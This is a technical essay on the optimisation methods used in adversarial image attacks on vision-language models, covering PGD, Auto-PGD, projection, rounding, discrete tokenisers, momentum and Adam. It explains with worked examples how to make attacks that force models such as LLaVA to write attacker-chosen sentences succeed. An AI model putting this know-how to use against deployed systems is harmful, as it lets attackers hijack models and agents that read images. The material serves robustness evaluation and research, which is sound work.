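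In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017), failures depended on the target. Xu, Chen and colleagues attacked models that answer questions about images, starting each search at a random point. They had difficulty when the target answer didn't fit the question, as "blue" wouldn't fit "How many boats are there?". Starting from a different point wouldn't remove that mismatch. Perhaps no allowed image produces such an answer, or perhaps one exists but is much harder to find. Their attack on a captioning model failed for only 17 of 5,000 combinations of image and target caption, but they counted an attack as a success if any of the model's top five captions was similar to the target.

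Wang and colleagues offer little evidence of their own for local optima. Their main text reports no restarts, loss curve or step size for the failed PGD run. Each search began at the unaltered image, and PGD involves no randomness after that, so repeating it with the same settings would follow essentially the same path. In a later experiment, their own attack still succeeded in 71% of attempts on Phi-3, another VLM, without either of their proposed remedies. Local optima evidently don't trap the search for most images and targets on that model.

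### The case against a fixed step size

*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping et al., 2019) describes attacks like PGD as highly sensitive to step size when run without restarts. Choosing the step size at random gave better results than standard PGD on two sets of small images, without extra computation.

VLM attacks are sensitive to step size as well. Wang and colleagues varied the learning rate, which scales each update, in their attack on Phi-3. The success rate was 10% at the lowest learning rate and 91% at the highest. They attribute the low figure to insufficient updates, so the search had moved too little rather than stalled. Steps that are too large cause a different problem, and the late fluctuations that Wang, Liu and colleagues saw in their fixed-step VLM attacks are probably an example.

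In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) criticise the fixed step size on three grounds. It doesn't guarantee convergence even on a convex problem, where any local optimum is also the best point. It doesn't depend on how many steps the attacker can run, and in their tests the loss levelled off early, so a long run was often little better than a short one. It also stays the same whether or not the loss is still improving.

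Their replacement, Auto-PGD, begins with a step of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to take a pixel from one end of its interval to the other. Written for a loss that the attacker wants to minimise, each iteration computes

$$z_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \eta \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big),$$

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big).$$

The point $z_{k+1}$ is where ordinary PGD would go with a step of $\eta$. Auto-PGD goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move, which is a simple form of momentum. (The very first step is an ordinary PGD step, because there is no previous move.)

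Auto-PGD decides at certain checkpoints whether to halve the step size $\eta$. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so they are further apart at the beginning, when the search is still exploring. Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint improved the loss, or if the step size didn't change at the last checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far. It returns the best image from the whole run.

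The two-pixel example from the introduction to PGD shows how this helps. The loss was $6 - a + \tfrac{1}{8}(b+2)^2$, with a budget of four levels and the best allowed point at $a = 4$, $b = -2$. With a fixed step of three levels, PGD ended up alternating between losses of 2.125 and 2.5. Auto-PGD begins with a step of eight levels:

| Iteration | $a$ | $b$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
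| 1 | 4 | −4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3.125 |
| 3 | 4 | −1.5 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | 2.5 |

The second pixel swings widely, and only two of the four iterations lower the loss. At a checkpoint here, Auto-PGD would halve the step to four levels and go back to $b = -1.5$. Each further halving makes the swings smaller, so $b$ can settle closer to −2. The search always keeps the best point it has found.

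Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 classifiers trained to resist attacks. With the usual log-probability loss, Auto-PGD was stronger than the best of the six on 32 classifiers. But the average difference was small. The classifiers labelled 54.00% of images correctly under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest. So a good fixed step is almost as strong as Auto-PGD on average, but someone testing an unfamiliar model doesn't know in advance which step is good.

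They also describe a real plateau, in a classifier so confident in the correct labels that almost every gradient entry rounded to zero and PGD had no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, restored the gradient and made the attack much more effective. This plateau occurs because an untargeted attack tries to lower the probability of the correct label when that probability is almost 1. A targeted attack with the log-probability loss doesn't have this problem at the start, when the target tokens are still improbable. A VLM could still have plateaus for other reasons, for example if the gradient shrinks on its way back through the network.

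Malik and colleagues successfully attacked LLaVA with Auto-PGD. At least in their tests, solutions existed within the budget, and a search using gradients and projection could find them. The attacks also ran for 10,000 iterations, so it isn't clear how much of their success came from Auto-PGD's adaptive step size.

### What restarts can and cannot fix

If a share $p$ of random starting points leads to a solution, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent starts succeeds is

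$$1 - (1 - p)^n .$$

In the one-pixel example of a local optimum, every start below $u = -1$ leads to the better optimum. These starts cover three eighths of the interval, so at least one of five random starts succeeds about 90% of the time. If only one start in 10,000 worked, 10,000 restarts would have just a 63% chance of finding a solution. At 500 steps each, they would take five million forward and backward passes, which is feasible for a small digit classifier but hardly for a VLM with billions of parameters.

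It may be better to choose the starting point well. In experiments by Shahgir and colleagues, 50 steps from SPARK's starting points succeeded 63.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for 300 steps from random starts. But they first had to train SPARK, using 50,400 pairs of images.

Restarts help a search stuck on a plateau only if some of the starting points lie outside it. Random noise is a poor way to find such points because most of its effects on the loss cancel out. The starting points may be far apart in pixel space, yet the model may respond to all of them almost as it does to the original image.

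Restarts also don't help much when the step is too large. In the oscillation example, a start at $u = -1.5$ would land exactly on the minimum after one step, but with hundreds of thousands of pixels, no starting point will do this for all of them. Restarts can't find a solution if the budget contains none, but a hundred failed restarts don't prove that there is none, as the logit-squeezing results show.

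### Have local optima been shown for VLMs?

When PGD tries to make a VLM write a chosen sentence, bad local optima are still an assumption. They are plausible because one set of pixels has to make many tokens likely at once. The published loss plots are consistent with them but can't show whether PGD would get trapped, and the experiments that vary the starting point use other losses.

At least two other causes could explain the failure on LLaVA just as well: an unsuitable step size, or a raw probability that rounded to zero. Showing that local optima were responsible would require running PGD on the sequence loss from many starting points, with a step size that works, and finding that some runs reach the target while others settle at a clearly worse loss.

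## Does the projection step make the gradient discontinuous?

In standard PGD, the projection has no effect on the gradient. Wang and colleagues also blame the projection, which they say introduces "gradient discontinuities", and in their own attack they replace it with a sigmoid function to make the objective differentiable everywhere. Jumps and vanishing gradients do occur in image attacks, but they come from the sign function, clipping in the wrong part of the code, and steps that turn continuous values into discrete ones.

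### Where the projection acts

The attacker computes the gradient at $x_k$, which is already an allowed image, and projects only after moving the pixels. PGD therefore never differentiates the projection $\Pi$. Wang and colleagues' own formula has the same order, with the gradient inside the projection.

The projection step does not make the gradient discontinuous, because the gradient at an allowed image is the same with or without a budget. Any jump in the gradient between two nearby images comes from the model. Networks that use ReLU, an activation function with a kink at zero, have such jumps. Wang and colleagues describe VLM decoders as typically using smooth functions such as GELU.

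For a pixel with an allowed interval from $l$ to $h$, the projection is

$$\Pi(v) = \min(\max(v, l), h).$$

The projection's graph is flat, then rises with a slope of 1, then is flat again, so it has two kinks but no jumps. Its derivative does jump, from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Wang and colleagues may have this in mind, but PGD never uses that derivative.

The projection also never increases the distance between two values, so it cannot make a small error in a step larger. If a pixel may range from 96 to 104, the values 103 and 106 are three levels apart before projection and one level apart afterwards, while 106 and 109 both become 104. The distance a pixel can move also shrinks gradually to zero at the limit. With a step of three levels, a pixel at 102 can rise by two, a pixel at 103 by one and a pixel at 104 by none.

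*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) compares PGD with the classical projected gradient method from optimisation theory and finds that both clip to the same box, but PGD takes the sign of the gradient. For a smooth loss and a small enough step size, the classical method lowers the loss at every iteration until it reaches a point that satisfies the conditions for a constrained optimum. This guarantee would fail if the projection caused serious discontinuities.

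### One pixel at its limit

Let $u$ be the change in one pixel, in levels, with a budget of four levels and a step of one. Suppose the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{8}(u - c)^2,$$

where $c$ depends on the other pixels and is 6 at first. Starting from $u = 0$, PGD reaches $u = 4$ in four steps. The gradient there is −0.5, so the next step proposes $u = 5$ and the projection returns the pixel to 4. This repeats for as long as $c$ stays at 6, which does no harm because 4 is a constrained optimum, the best allowed value.

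If the other pixels change and $c$ becomes 1, the gradient at $u = 4$ becomes +0.75, and PGD starts lowering the pixel at the next step.

The outcome is different if the attacker puts the clipping *inside* the loss. The search then changes a free variable $v$, the model receives $\Pi(v)$, and backpropagation runs through the clipping. While $c$ is 6, $v$ rises to 4 and then to 5, because common software still passes the gradient through at the limit itself. At $v = 5$ the model receives a change of 4, and would receive the same change if $v$ were slightly larger or smaller, so the gradient is zero and stays zero when $c$ changes.

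| Steps after $c$ changes to 1 | Pixel with projection after the step | Loss | Pixel with clipping inside the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.125 | 4 (stored as 5) | 1.125 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 (stored as 5) | 1.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.125 | 4 (stored as 5) | 1.125 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 (stored as 5) | 1.125 |

This mistake is easy to make because attack code often stores the perturbation separately, adds it to the original image and clips the sum to the range from 0 to 1 before running the model. If the attacker then projects the perturbation only onto the budget, a pixel that began at 254 out of 255 can have a stored change of +4, although clipping reduces any change above +1 to +1. From then on its gradient is zero. A random start can cause this before the first step. Half of the possible random changes to a black pixel are negative, and these leave it black with no gradient. Photographs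 with white skies or black borders have many pixels like this.

*TACO* (2024), which optimises camouflage patterns to hide trucks from object detectors, makes a claim similar to Wang and colleagues', that clipping after each update can "zero out" gradient information when many pixels leave the valid range. As the table shows, clipping inside the loss can do this, but clipping after the update does not, because the next gradient is computed at the clipped values.

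### The jump in the sign function

The discontinuity in PGD is in the sign function, not the projection step. PGD lowers a pixel by the full step $\alpha$ if its gradient is +0.001 and raises it by $\alpha$ if its gradient is −0.001, so this tiny change in the gradient changes the move by $2\alpha$.

This matters most for pixels whose best value lies inside the allowed interval, where the gradient crosses zero. In the two-pixel example from the introduction to PGD, the second pixel alternated between 197 and 200 and never reached 198. The projection did not cause this, because both values were allowed. Smoothing the projection while keeping the sign function and the step size would not have helped. A smaller step would have helped, as would a step that shrinks with the gradient.

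A fixed step can also make the search repeat itself. If every step is one brightness level and the budget is a whole number of levels, PGD can visit only a finite set of images. Plain PGD chooses each step from the current image alone, so once it returns to an image it has visited, it repeats the same loop forever. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses this looping to stop runs early without weakening the attack. This can save many iterations, since a strong PGD attack may need thousands.

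### Momentum and the projection

The projection does cause trouble when the attacker adds momentum. Suppose the attacker follows the sign of a running average

$$m_k = 0.9\,m_{k-1} + 0.1\,g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the current gradient of one pixel. If the gradient has been +1 for a long time, the pixel has reached its lower limit and $m$ is practically +1. The other pixels then change, and the gradient flips to −1. After $k$ further steps the average is $2 \times 0.9^k - 1$:

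| Steps since the gradient flipped | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average $m$ | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

For six steps, the attacker pushes the pixel down and the projection puts it back. The pixel starts to rise only on the seventh step, whereas plain PGD would have raised it on the first. The delay is longer if the new gradient is weaker than the old one. With a new gradient of −0.1, the average doesn't change sign until step 23.

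An average responds late even without limits. The projection adds a mismatch between the average and how the pixel has moved. A pixel that has been at its limit for 50 steps hasn't moved, but its average is the same as if the pixel had kept falling.

The heavy-ball method, the classical form of momentum, avoids this by adding a fraction of the previous move to each step. *Adapting Step-size* (2023) compares this method with the momentum used in attacks. A pixel at its limit has a previous move of zero, so no momentum keeps it there when its gradient flips. Auto-PGD also uses the previous move, so it avoids the problem too.

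Some attacks have momentum in name only. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* includes a comparison with PA-Attack, an attack on the image encoder whose published code updates each pixel's direction by

$$v \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}\big(0.9\,v + \operatorname{sign}(g)\big).$$

Since $v$ is 1 or −1, the term $0.9v$ cannot outweigh $\operatorname{sign}(g)$, so the new direction is the sign of the current gradient unless that gradient is exactly zero. This removes the delay but also the averaging, which leaves ordinary PGD.

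### Three ways to keep pixels in range

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared projection after each step, clipping inside the loss, and a change of variables using the smooth function tanh. They expected projection to work poorly with momentum, because clipping a pixel changes the starting point of the next update unexpectedly. They also expected clipping inside the loss to get stuck on flat spots.

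They tested all three on 1,000 targeted attacks against a classifier of handwritten MNIST digits. The search minimised a weighted sum of the distortion and a loss, with no fixed limit on the distortion, and pixels only had to stay between black and white. The pixel limits still matter for MNIST because the digits have a black background, so most pixels start at their lower limit. For each attack they tried 20 weights and ran Adam, an optimiser that includes momentum, for 10,000 iterations at each weight. With their best loss, a margin between logits, every attack succeeded, so the methods are compared by average distortion, measured as straight-line distance.

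| Target label | Projection after each step | Clipping inside the loss | Change of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.95 | 2.18 | 1.94 |
| Chosen at random | 3.41 | 4.11 | 3.47 |
| Hardest | 5.89 | 7.50 | 6.03 |

Clipping inside the loss was clearly worse, as expected. Projection did about as well as the smooth change of variables, even though Adam uses momentum and should have exposed projection's conflict with it. A delay of several steps may not matter much over 10,000 iterations. The log-probability loss gave the same ranking for random targets, with distortions of 4.11 for projection, 4.35 for the change of variables and 5.21 for clipping.

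Three of their losses used the model's probabilities directly, as Wang and colleagues' equations do. With these losses and random targets, projection succeeded in 71–74% of attempts and the change of variables in 44–55%. However, projection was not clearly better, because its successful attacks needed two to five times as much distortion on average, which might exceed a strict budget.

The experiment used a small classifier and didn't take the sign of the gradient, so it can't show what happened on LLaVA. But it compared projection directly with a smooth alternative and gave no sign that projection harms the search. Malik and colleagues' successful attacks on LLaVA also suggest that projection isn't harmful, since they used Auto-PGD, which projects twice in every iteration.

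### Rounding to whole brightness levels

Between the search and the language model, an image may pass through steps that really are discontinuous or that block gradients, and these can ruin a robustness test. But if Wang and colleagues used the same code for PGD and their own attack, these steps would have affected both, so they wouldn't explain why only PGD failed.

Rounding is the most common source of discontinuity. The search uses continuous brightness values, but an ordinary image file stores only whole-number levels. Rounding is a step function, with a derivative of zero on each step and a jump between steps. Attackers usually leave it out of the search and round only the finished image.

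Rounding can harm the attack, depending on how the rounding errors relate to the gradient. If the errors are random, up to half a level in either direction, and all gradient entries have the same magnitude, the errors' effects on the loss mostly cancel. For a 336 × 336 colour image, their typical combined effect is then about 2,000 times smaller than the effect of moving every pixel one level in the best direction. That could still undo an attack whose target token is barely the most probable. But the errors aren't always random. If the search has changed every pixel by 0.4 levels, rounding removes the entire perturbation.

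Small budgets are therefore the most sensitive to rounding. At $\varepsilon$ = 1/255, a pixel in the saved file can only be unchanged, one level higher or one level lower. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* tests this budget with PGD steps of half a level. If the original image has whole levels, every pixel that hasn't reached a limit lies exactly halfway between two levels after an odd number of steps, and rounding either cancels its change or enlarges it. Rounding doesn't affect pixels at their limits, because the limits are whole levels.

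In the same paper, PGD runs stop as soon as every target token ranks first under teacher forcing. This check uses the unrounded image, so an attack that passes may still fail after rounding. The reported results come from the model's answers to the rounded images, which the researchers save as PNG files because PNG is lossless.

When rounding stopped an adversarial image from working, Carlini and Wagner searched nearby images with integer pixel values, changing one pixel at a time. This search never failed in their tests. On a VLM, each trial would require another pass through a much larger model.

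### Resizing and cutting into patches

A VLM's preprocessing code resizes the image, rescales the brightness values and cuts the result into patches. This code often uses an image library such as PIL, which doesn't record the information backpropagation needs, so the gradient stops before it reaches the original pixels.

The calculations themselves are mostly smooth. For example, a simple way to halve an image's width is to average neighbouring pixels:

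$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}q.$$

If the gradient with respect to $r$ is 0.8, the gradients with respect to $p$ and $q$ are each 0.4. Cutting the image into patches only moves values to new positions, so each gradient entry goes back to the pixel whose value was moved. The number of patches can jump when the image size changes, but the attack changes only brightness values, so the number stays fixed.

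An attacker can therefore rewrite the preprocessing with operations that support gradients. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) does this in PyTorch for resizing and patch extraction. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* does the same for each model it tests. The final test should still use the original code, because the two versions may differ slightly, for instance in how they blend neighbouring pixels, and an image that works with the rewritten version may fail with the original.

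Resizing can also introduce rounding in the middle of the pipeline. If $p$ rises by one level and $q$ stays the same, $r$ rises by half a level, and a library that stores only whole levels will either lose the change or double it. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* avoids this by optimising and saving each image at a size that the processor does not resize.

### Image tokenisers with a fixed set of codes

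LLaVA's visual tokens can take any value, but some other VLMs use a *discrete image tokeniser*. Its encoder computes a vector for each part of the image and then replaces it with the nearest entry in a fixed list of codes. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* that this replacement is piecewise constant. A small change in the vector usually has no effect, but the output changes abruptly if the vector crosses a boundary between two codes. The true gradient with respect to the pixels is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't give PGD a direction in which to change the image.

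The usual solution is a *straight-through* gradient. The attacker uses the real codes in the forward pass but backpropagates as if the replacement had returned its input unchanged. Suppose the codes are 0 and 1, the encoder outputs 0.3, and the loss is $(q - 1)^2$, where $q$ is the chosen code. The nearest code is 0, so the loss is 1. The true gradient with respect to the encoder's output is zero, but the straight-through gradient is −2. Gradient descent then raises the output until it passes 0.5, when the code becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.

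A straight-through gradient is only a guess about how the loss changes across the boundary. If the loss were $(q - 0.4)^2$, the gradient at code 0 would also push the output upwards, but switching to code 1 would increase the loss from 0.16 to 0.36. The gradient would then push the output back down, and the search could keep crossing the boundary back and forth.

In practice the guess is often good enough. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used straight-through gradients against FuseLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its average accuracy across four tasks fell from 77.3% to 4.0% at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and to 0.6% at 4/255. They also attacked a VLM built on a discrete tokeniser called UniTok. After 2,000 iterations of Auto-PGD at 4/255, the VLM wrote the whole target sentence in each of the few hand-picked examples they show, even though the attack involved both a projection and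 a real discontinuity.

The attacker can also avoid the codes by computing a loss on the encoder's output before the replacement. In another experiment, Bhagwatkar and colleagues altered a photograph so that this output resembled that of a second photograph. The VLM then captioned a picture of a train as a panda in a zoo enclosure, although the attack had used only the tokeniser and not the language model.

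Changing the codes is not enough to change what the model does. Failed attacks on FuseLIP still changed at least 125 of the 128 codes on average. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, tested this with two versions of a PGD attack on MedITok, a tokeniser for medical images. Both versions push the encoder's vectors across the boundaries between codes, but one stops once a code has changed and the other continues. The budget was equivalent to one brightness level.

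A simple classifier that diagnosed images from the codes scored 0.92 on unaltered images, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The version that stopped at the boundary changed 99.3% of the codes but lowered the score only to 0.87. The version that continued past it changed 98.6% of the codes and lowered the score to 0.24.

Neighbouring codes evidently have similar effects on the classifier, so crossing one boundary makes little difference. The function has many jumps, but if most are small, it behaves much like a smooth function over longer distances. This probably also explains why straight-through gradients work as well as they do.

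## What do momentum and Adam change?

Wang and colleagues replaced PGD's update with Adam "to improve convergence stability". Adam, the usual optimiser for training neural networks, keeps running averages of each pixel's gradient and squared gradient. A simpler change is to keep PGD's sign step and add only momentum, so that the step follows a running total of past gradients.

### Momentum before the sign

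Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced the version that most attacks use. Written for a loss that the attacker wants to minimise, each iteration computes

$$s_k = \mu\, s_{k-1} + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_k)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_k) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \alpha \operatorname{sign}(s_k)\big).$$

Dividing by $\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute gradient entries, gives every iteration's gradient the same total size, so one steep point cannot dominate the accumulated gradient. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Setting $\mu = 0$ gives ordinary PGD, while $\mu = 1$ keeps every past gradient at full weight.

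Dong and colleagues took ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, which together cannot exceed the budget, so their formula has no projection. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) includes clipping after each step in its update, as above.

Because the sign comes last, momentum can change the direction in which a pixel moves but not how far.

### Adam's update

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, compute two averages for each pixel. With $g_k$ as the pixel's current gradient,

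$$m_k = \beta_1 m_{k-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_k, \qquad v_k = \beta_2 v_{k-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_k^2,$$

$$\hat m_k = \frac{m_k}{1-\beta_1^k}, \qquad \hat v_k = \frac{v_k}{1-\beta_2^k}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k} + \xi}.$$

Their suggested settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\xi = 10^{-8}$, where $\xi$ prevents division by zero. Wang and colleagues call the two averages first-order and second-order momentum, but neither involves second derivatives.

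At the first step, $m_1 = 0.1\,g_1$ and $v_1 = 0.001\,g_1^2$. Dividing by $1 - 0.9$ and $1 - 0.999$ turns these into $g_1$ and $g_1^2$, so the pixel moves by

$$-\alpha\, \frac{g_1}{|g_1| + \xi} \approx -\alpha \operatorname{sign}(g_1).$$

Adam's first step is a PGD step. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and bias correction divides each average to make up for its starting at zero. Without this correction, the first step would be 3.2 times as large, because the average of squares catches up more slowly. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that under a constant gradient the corrected averages are exact from the first step, while the uncorrected average of squares takes about 1,000 steps to catch up.

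With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$, every Adam step is a sign step, as in PGD. So Adam adds a memory of past gradients and a step that shrinks when recent gradients differ in sign.

Unlike PGD, Adam takes different steps for the target's raw probability and for its logarithm, even in exact arithmetic. If the gradient of the raw probability is $10^{-20}$, the constant $\xi$ is far larger than $\sqrt{\hat v_k}$, so the pixel moves only about $10^{-12}\alpha$. This is another reason to think that Wang and colleagues' code used the logarithm, whatever their equations show.

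### Gradients that disagree and gradients that don't

Suppose that a pixel's gradient alternates between +1 and −1. PGD moves the pixel down by $\alpha$, up by $\alpha$, and so on forever. For Adam, the squared gradient is always 1, so $\hat v_k = 1$ and the step size depends only on the average $m_k$. After a while $m_k$ alternates between $+a$ and $-a$. Each new value is 0.9 times the old one, which has the opposite sign, plus 0.1 times the new gradient:

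$$a = -0.9\,a + 0.1, \qquad a = \frac{0.1}{1.9} \approx 0.053 .$$

The steps therefore settle at about 5% of the size of PGD's. Adam's first step is full size, its third is 34% and its nineteenth is still 7%.

The table compares this pattern with two others. A positive gradient lowers the pixel's value. Momentum and Adam both use a decay of 0.9.

| Pixel's gradient | PGD | Momentum, then sign | Adam, once settled |
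|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1, … | Full steps, down and up | Full steps, down and up | 5% steps, down and up |
| +1, −0.5, +1, −0.5, … | Full steps, down and up | Full steps, always down | Steps of 27–37%, always down |
| 0.001 every time | Full steps, always down | Full steps, always down | Full steps, always down |

In the second row, the average gradient clearly favours moving down, but PGD makes no progress because it gives +1 and −0.5 equal weight. Momentum and Adam both move in the right direction. When the gradient is tiny but steady, as in the last row, Adam has no advantage over PGD, because $\hat m_k$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_k}$ are both 0.001 and their ratio is 1.

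Kingma and Ba designed Adam for training, where each gradient is noisy because it comes from a random sample of the data. An attack on one image with a fixed prompt and target usually has no such noise. Without it, a pixel's gradient can switch back and forth between positive and negative only because the image keeps changing, such as when updates repeatedly overshoot the pixel's best value.

That happened to the second pixel in the two-pixel example from the introduction to PGD, whose best change was −2 levels. With the same step size of three levels, the two methods give:

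| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Adam | 0 | −3.0 | −3.8 | −3.1 | −1.9 | −1.0 | −0.7 | −1.1 |

At step 2 the gradient points back up, but Adam's running average of gradients still points down, so Adam overshoots further. After that its swings shrink, with turning points 1.8, 1.3 and 0.95 levels from the best value. Part of Adam's benefit to an attacker is therefore that it compensates for a badly chosen step size, which Auto-PGD also does.

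### Do the target tokens pull the pixels back and forth?

The target tokens' gradients often have opposite signs, and Adam's averaging does not resolve these conflicts because the gradients cancel when they are summed, before any optimiser uses them. If a pixel's gradient is −0.7 for "dog" and +0.6 for "asleep" at every step, the total is always −0.1 and Adam takes the same full steps as PGD.

Adam helps only if the total gradient changes sign. Suppose that brightening the pixel makes "dog" more likely, so that the gradient from "dog" weakens to −0.5 while the gradient from "asleep" stays at +0.6. The total becomes +0.1, PGD darkens the pixel again, and the next gradient is back at −0.1. If many pixels did this at once, PGD would keep taking full-size steps that disturb tokens it had just improved, over differences that hardly affect the loss. Adam would shrink those steps to a few percent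 of their size and leave the steps of pixels with steady gradients unchanged.

This is a plausible hypothesis for why Adam might do better on sentences than PGD. Testing it would require counting how often each pixel's gradient changes sign during an attack and checking whether the changes come from different tokens.

The available evidence is indirect. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* argues that when the image is updated one token at a time, tokens with little connection to the image could produce "inconsistent or contradictory gradient directions across the sequence". It recommends summing over the sequence instead. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026), a paper on defending VLMs against malicious images, derives under several assumptions that if the model would probably have written the first token anyway, that token's gradient can contain almost no information about what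 produces the later target tokens. But unrelated gradients need not point in opposing directions, and the derivation doesn't track how they change from step to step.

An experiment by Dong and colleagues on image classifiers is a closer analogy, because one set of pixels also had to satisfy several losses. They attacked four combinations of three networks by summing the networks' losses, with ten steps and a budget of 16/255. Plain sign steps succeeded in 93.8–98.2% of attempts, and momentum raised the rate in all four combinations, by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points. When they instead merged the networks' logits into a single loss, plain sign steps already succeeded at least 99.5% of the time and momentum added nothing. So momentum can help with a sum of losses, though the gain was small and the attack only had to make the networks wrong, not produce a particular answer.

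### Can momentum get past a local optimum?

In the main experiment by Dong and colleagues, momentum improved transfer, meaning success against networks whose gradients the attack had not used. For example, images made for one network fooled a second one 48.8% of the time with momentum and 22.8% without. Dong and colleagues say that momentum helps the search escape from poor local optima, but this experiment can't show that, because plain sign steps already fooled each of the four networks under attack on 98.6–100% of 1,000 photographs, compared with 98.5–100% for momentum.

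Dong and colleagues interpret the better transfer as a sign that the search avoided regions specific to one network. They also found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum. That is partly true by construction, since two successive running totals share all their terms but one. They suggest that steadier directions may also improve transfer by moving the pixels further from the original image.

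The one-pixel example from the section on local optima shows that momentum can escape a local optimum, but not reliably. The loss in that example has a local optimum at $u = 1$, a hump at $u = -1$ and its best point at $u = -4$. The table shows momentum with a decay of 0.9, applied to the raw gradient because there is only one pixel.

| Method | Step size (levels) | Path of $u$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
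| PGD | 1 | 0, 1, 1, … | Stays at the local optimum |
| Momentum, then sign | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 | Reaches the best point |
| Momentum, then sign | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 1, … | Keeps cycling between 0 and 1.5 |
| Adam | 1 | 0, 1, 1.7, 1.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, … | Swings back towards the local optimum |

With full-level steps, momentum carries the pixel past $u = 1$ to $u = 2$, where the loss is steep. The large gradient there outweighs the accumulated momentum and sends the pixel back over the hump. With half-level steps, the pixel turns back at 1.5, where the slope is gentler, and never builds up enough momentum to cross the hump. Adam takes shorter steps after a large gradient, which stops it from bouncing around an optimum but also makes it more likely to stay at a bad one. By the time it turns back at 1.7, its average of squared gradients includes a large one,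 so its later steps are too short to reach the hump.

Other update rules can have worse problems. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs simple problems with random gradients on which AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, converges to a local maximum of the loss, and reports similar behaviour with momentum.

### When the gradient changes scale

With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps, which may be the whole attack. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 1 for the first 500 steps and 0.01 for the next 500, always in the same direction. PGD takes 1,000 full steps. Adam takes full steps in the first half, but once $m_k$ has adjusted, its steps fall to about 1% of full size and recover to only 1.6% by the end, because $\hat v_k$ still includes the large gradients from the first half.

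The gradient of a sequence loss often shrinks late in a successful run, because target tokens that have become likely contribute little to it. The resulting short steps do no harm if every target token is already the most likely, but they slow the search if it has only reached a region where the gradient is small on the way to the target.

A gradient that suddenly grows has the opposite effect. Kingma and Ba calculate that if the gradient has been zero for a long time, one large gradient causes a step of up to $3.2\,\alpha$ with the default settings. If the large gradient persists, the step grows beyond this value, which they present as an upper bound, and reaches about $6.6\,\alpha$ on the twelfth step. Adding a projection to Adam keeps the attack within the budget, but many pixels may end up at their limits, where momentum causes the delay described in the section on projection.

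### Problems that Adam cannot solve

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found an error in Kingma and Ba's proof that Adam converges, and constructed convex problems on which it does not. One of them has a single variable $x$ between −1 and 1 and a loss that changes at every step, repeating the sequence $Cx$, $-x$, $-x$ with $C > 2$. The three slopes add up to $C - 2$, which is positive, so the best fixed choice is $x = -1$. Take $C = 3$, with $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 0.1$. Once the averages settle, Adam's moves are:

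| Gradient | $\sqrt{v}$ | Move in $x$, in units of $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 |

Each cycle moves $x$ up by about $0.68\,\alpha$, so $x$ ends at +1, the worst allowed point. The large gradient is three times as informative as the others, but Adam divides it by a correspondingly large number, and its effect on later steps soon fades. PGD would fail too, since it takes one step down for every two steps up. Plain gradient descent moves in the right direction because it keeps the gradient's size. Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest average of squared gradients so far, so a large gradient has a lasting effect.

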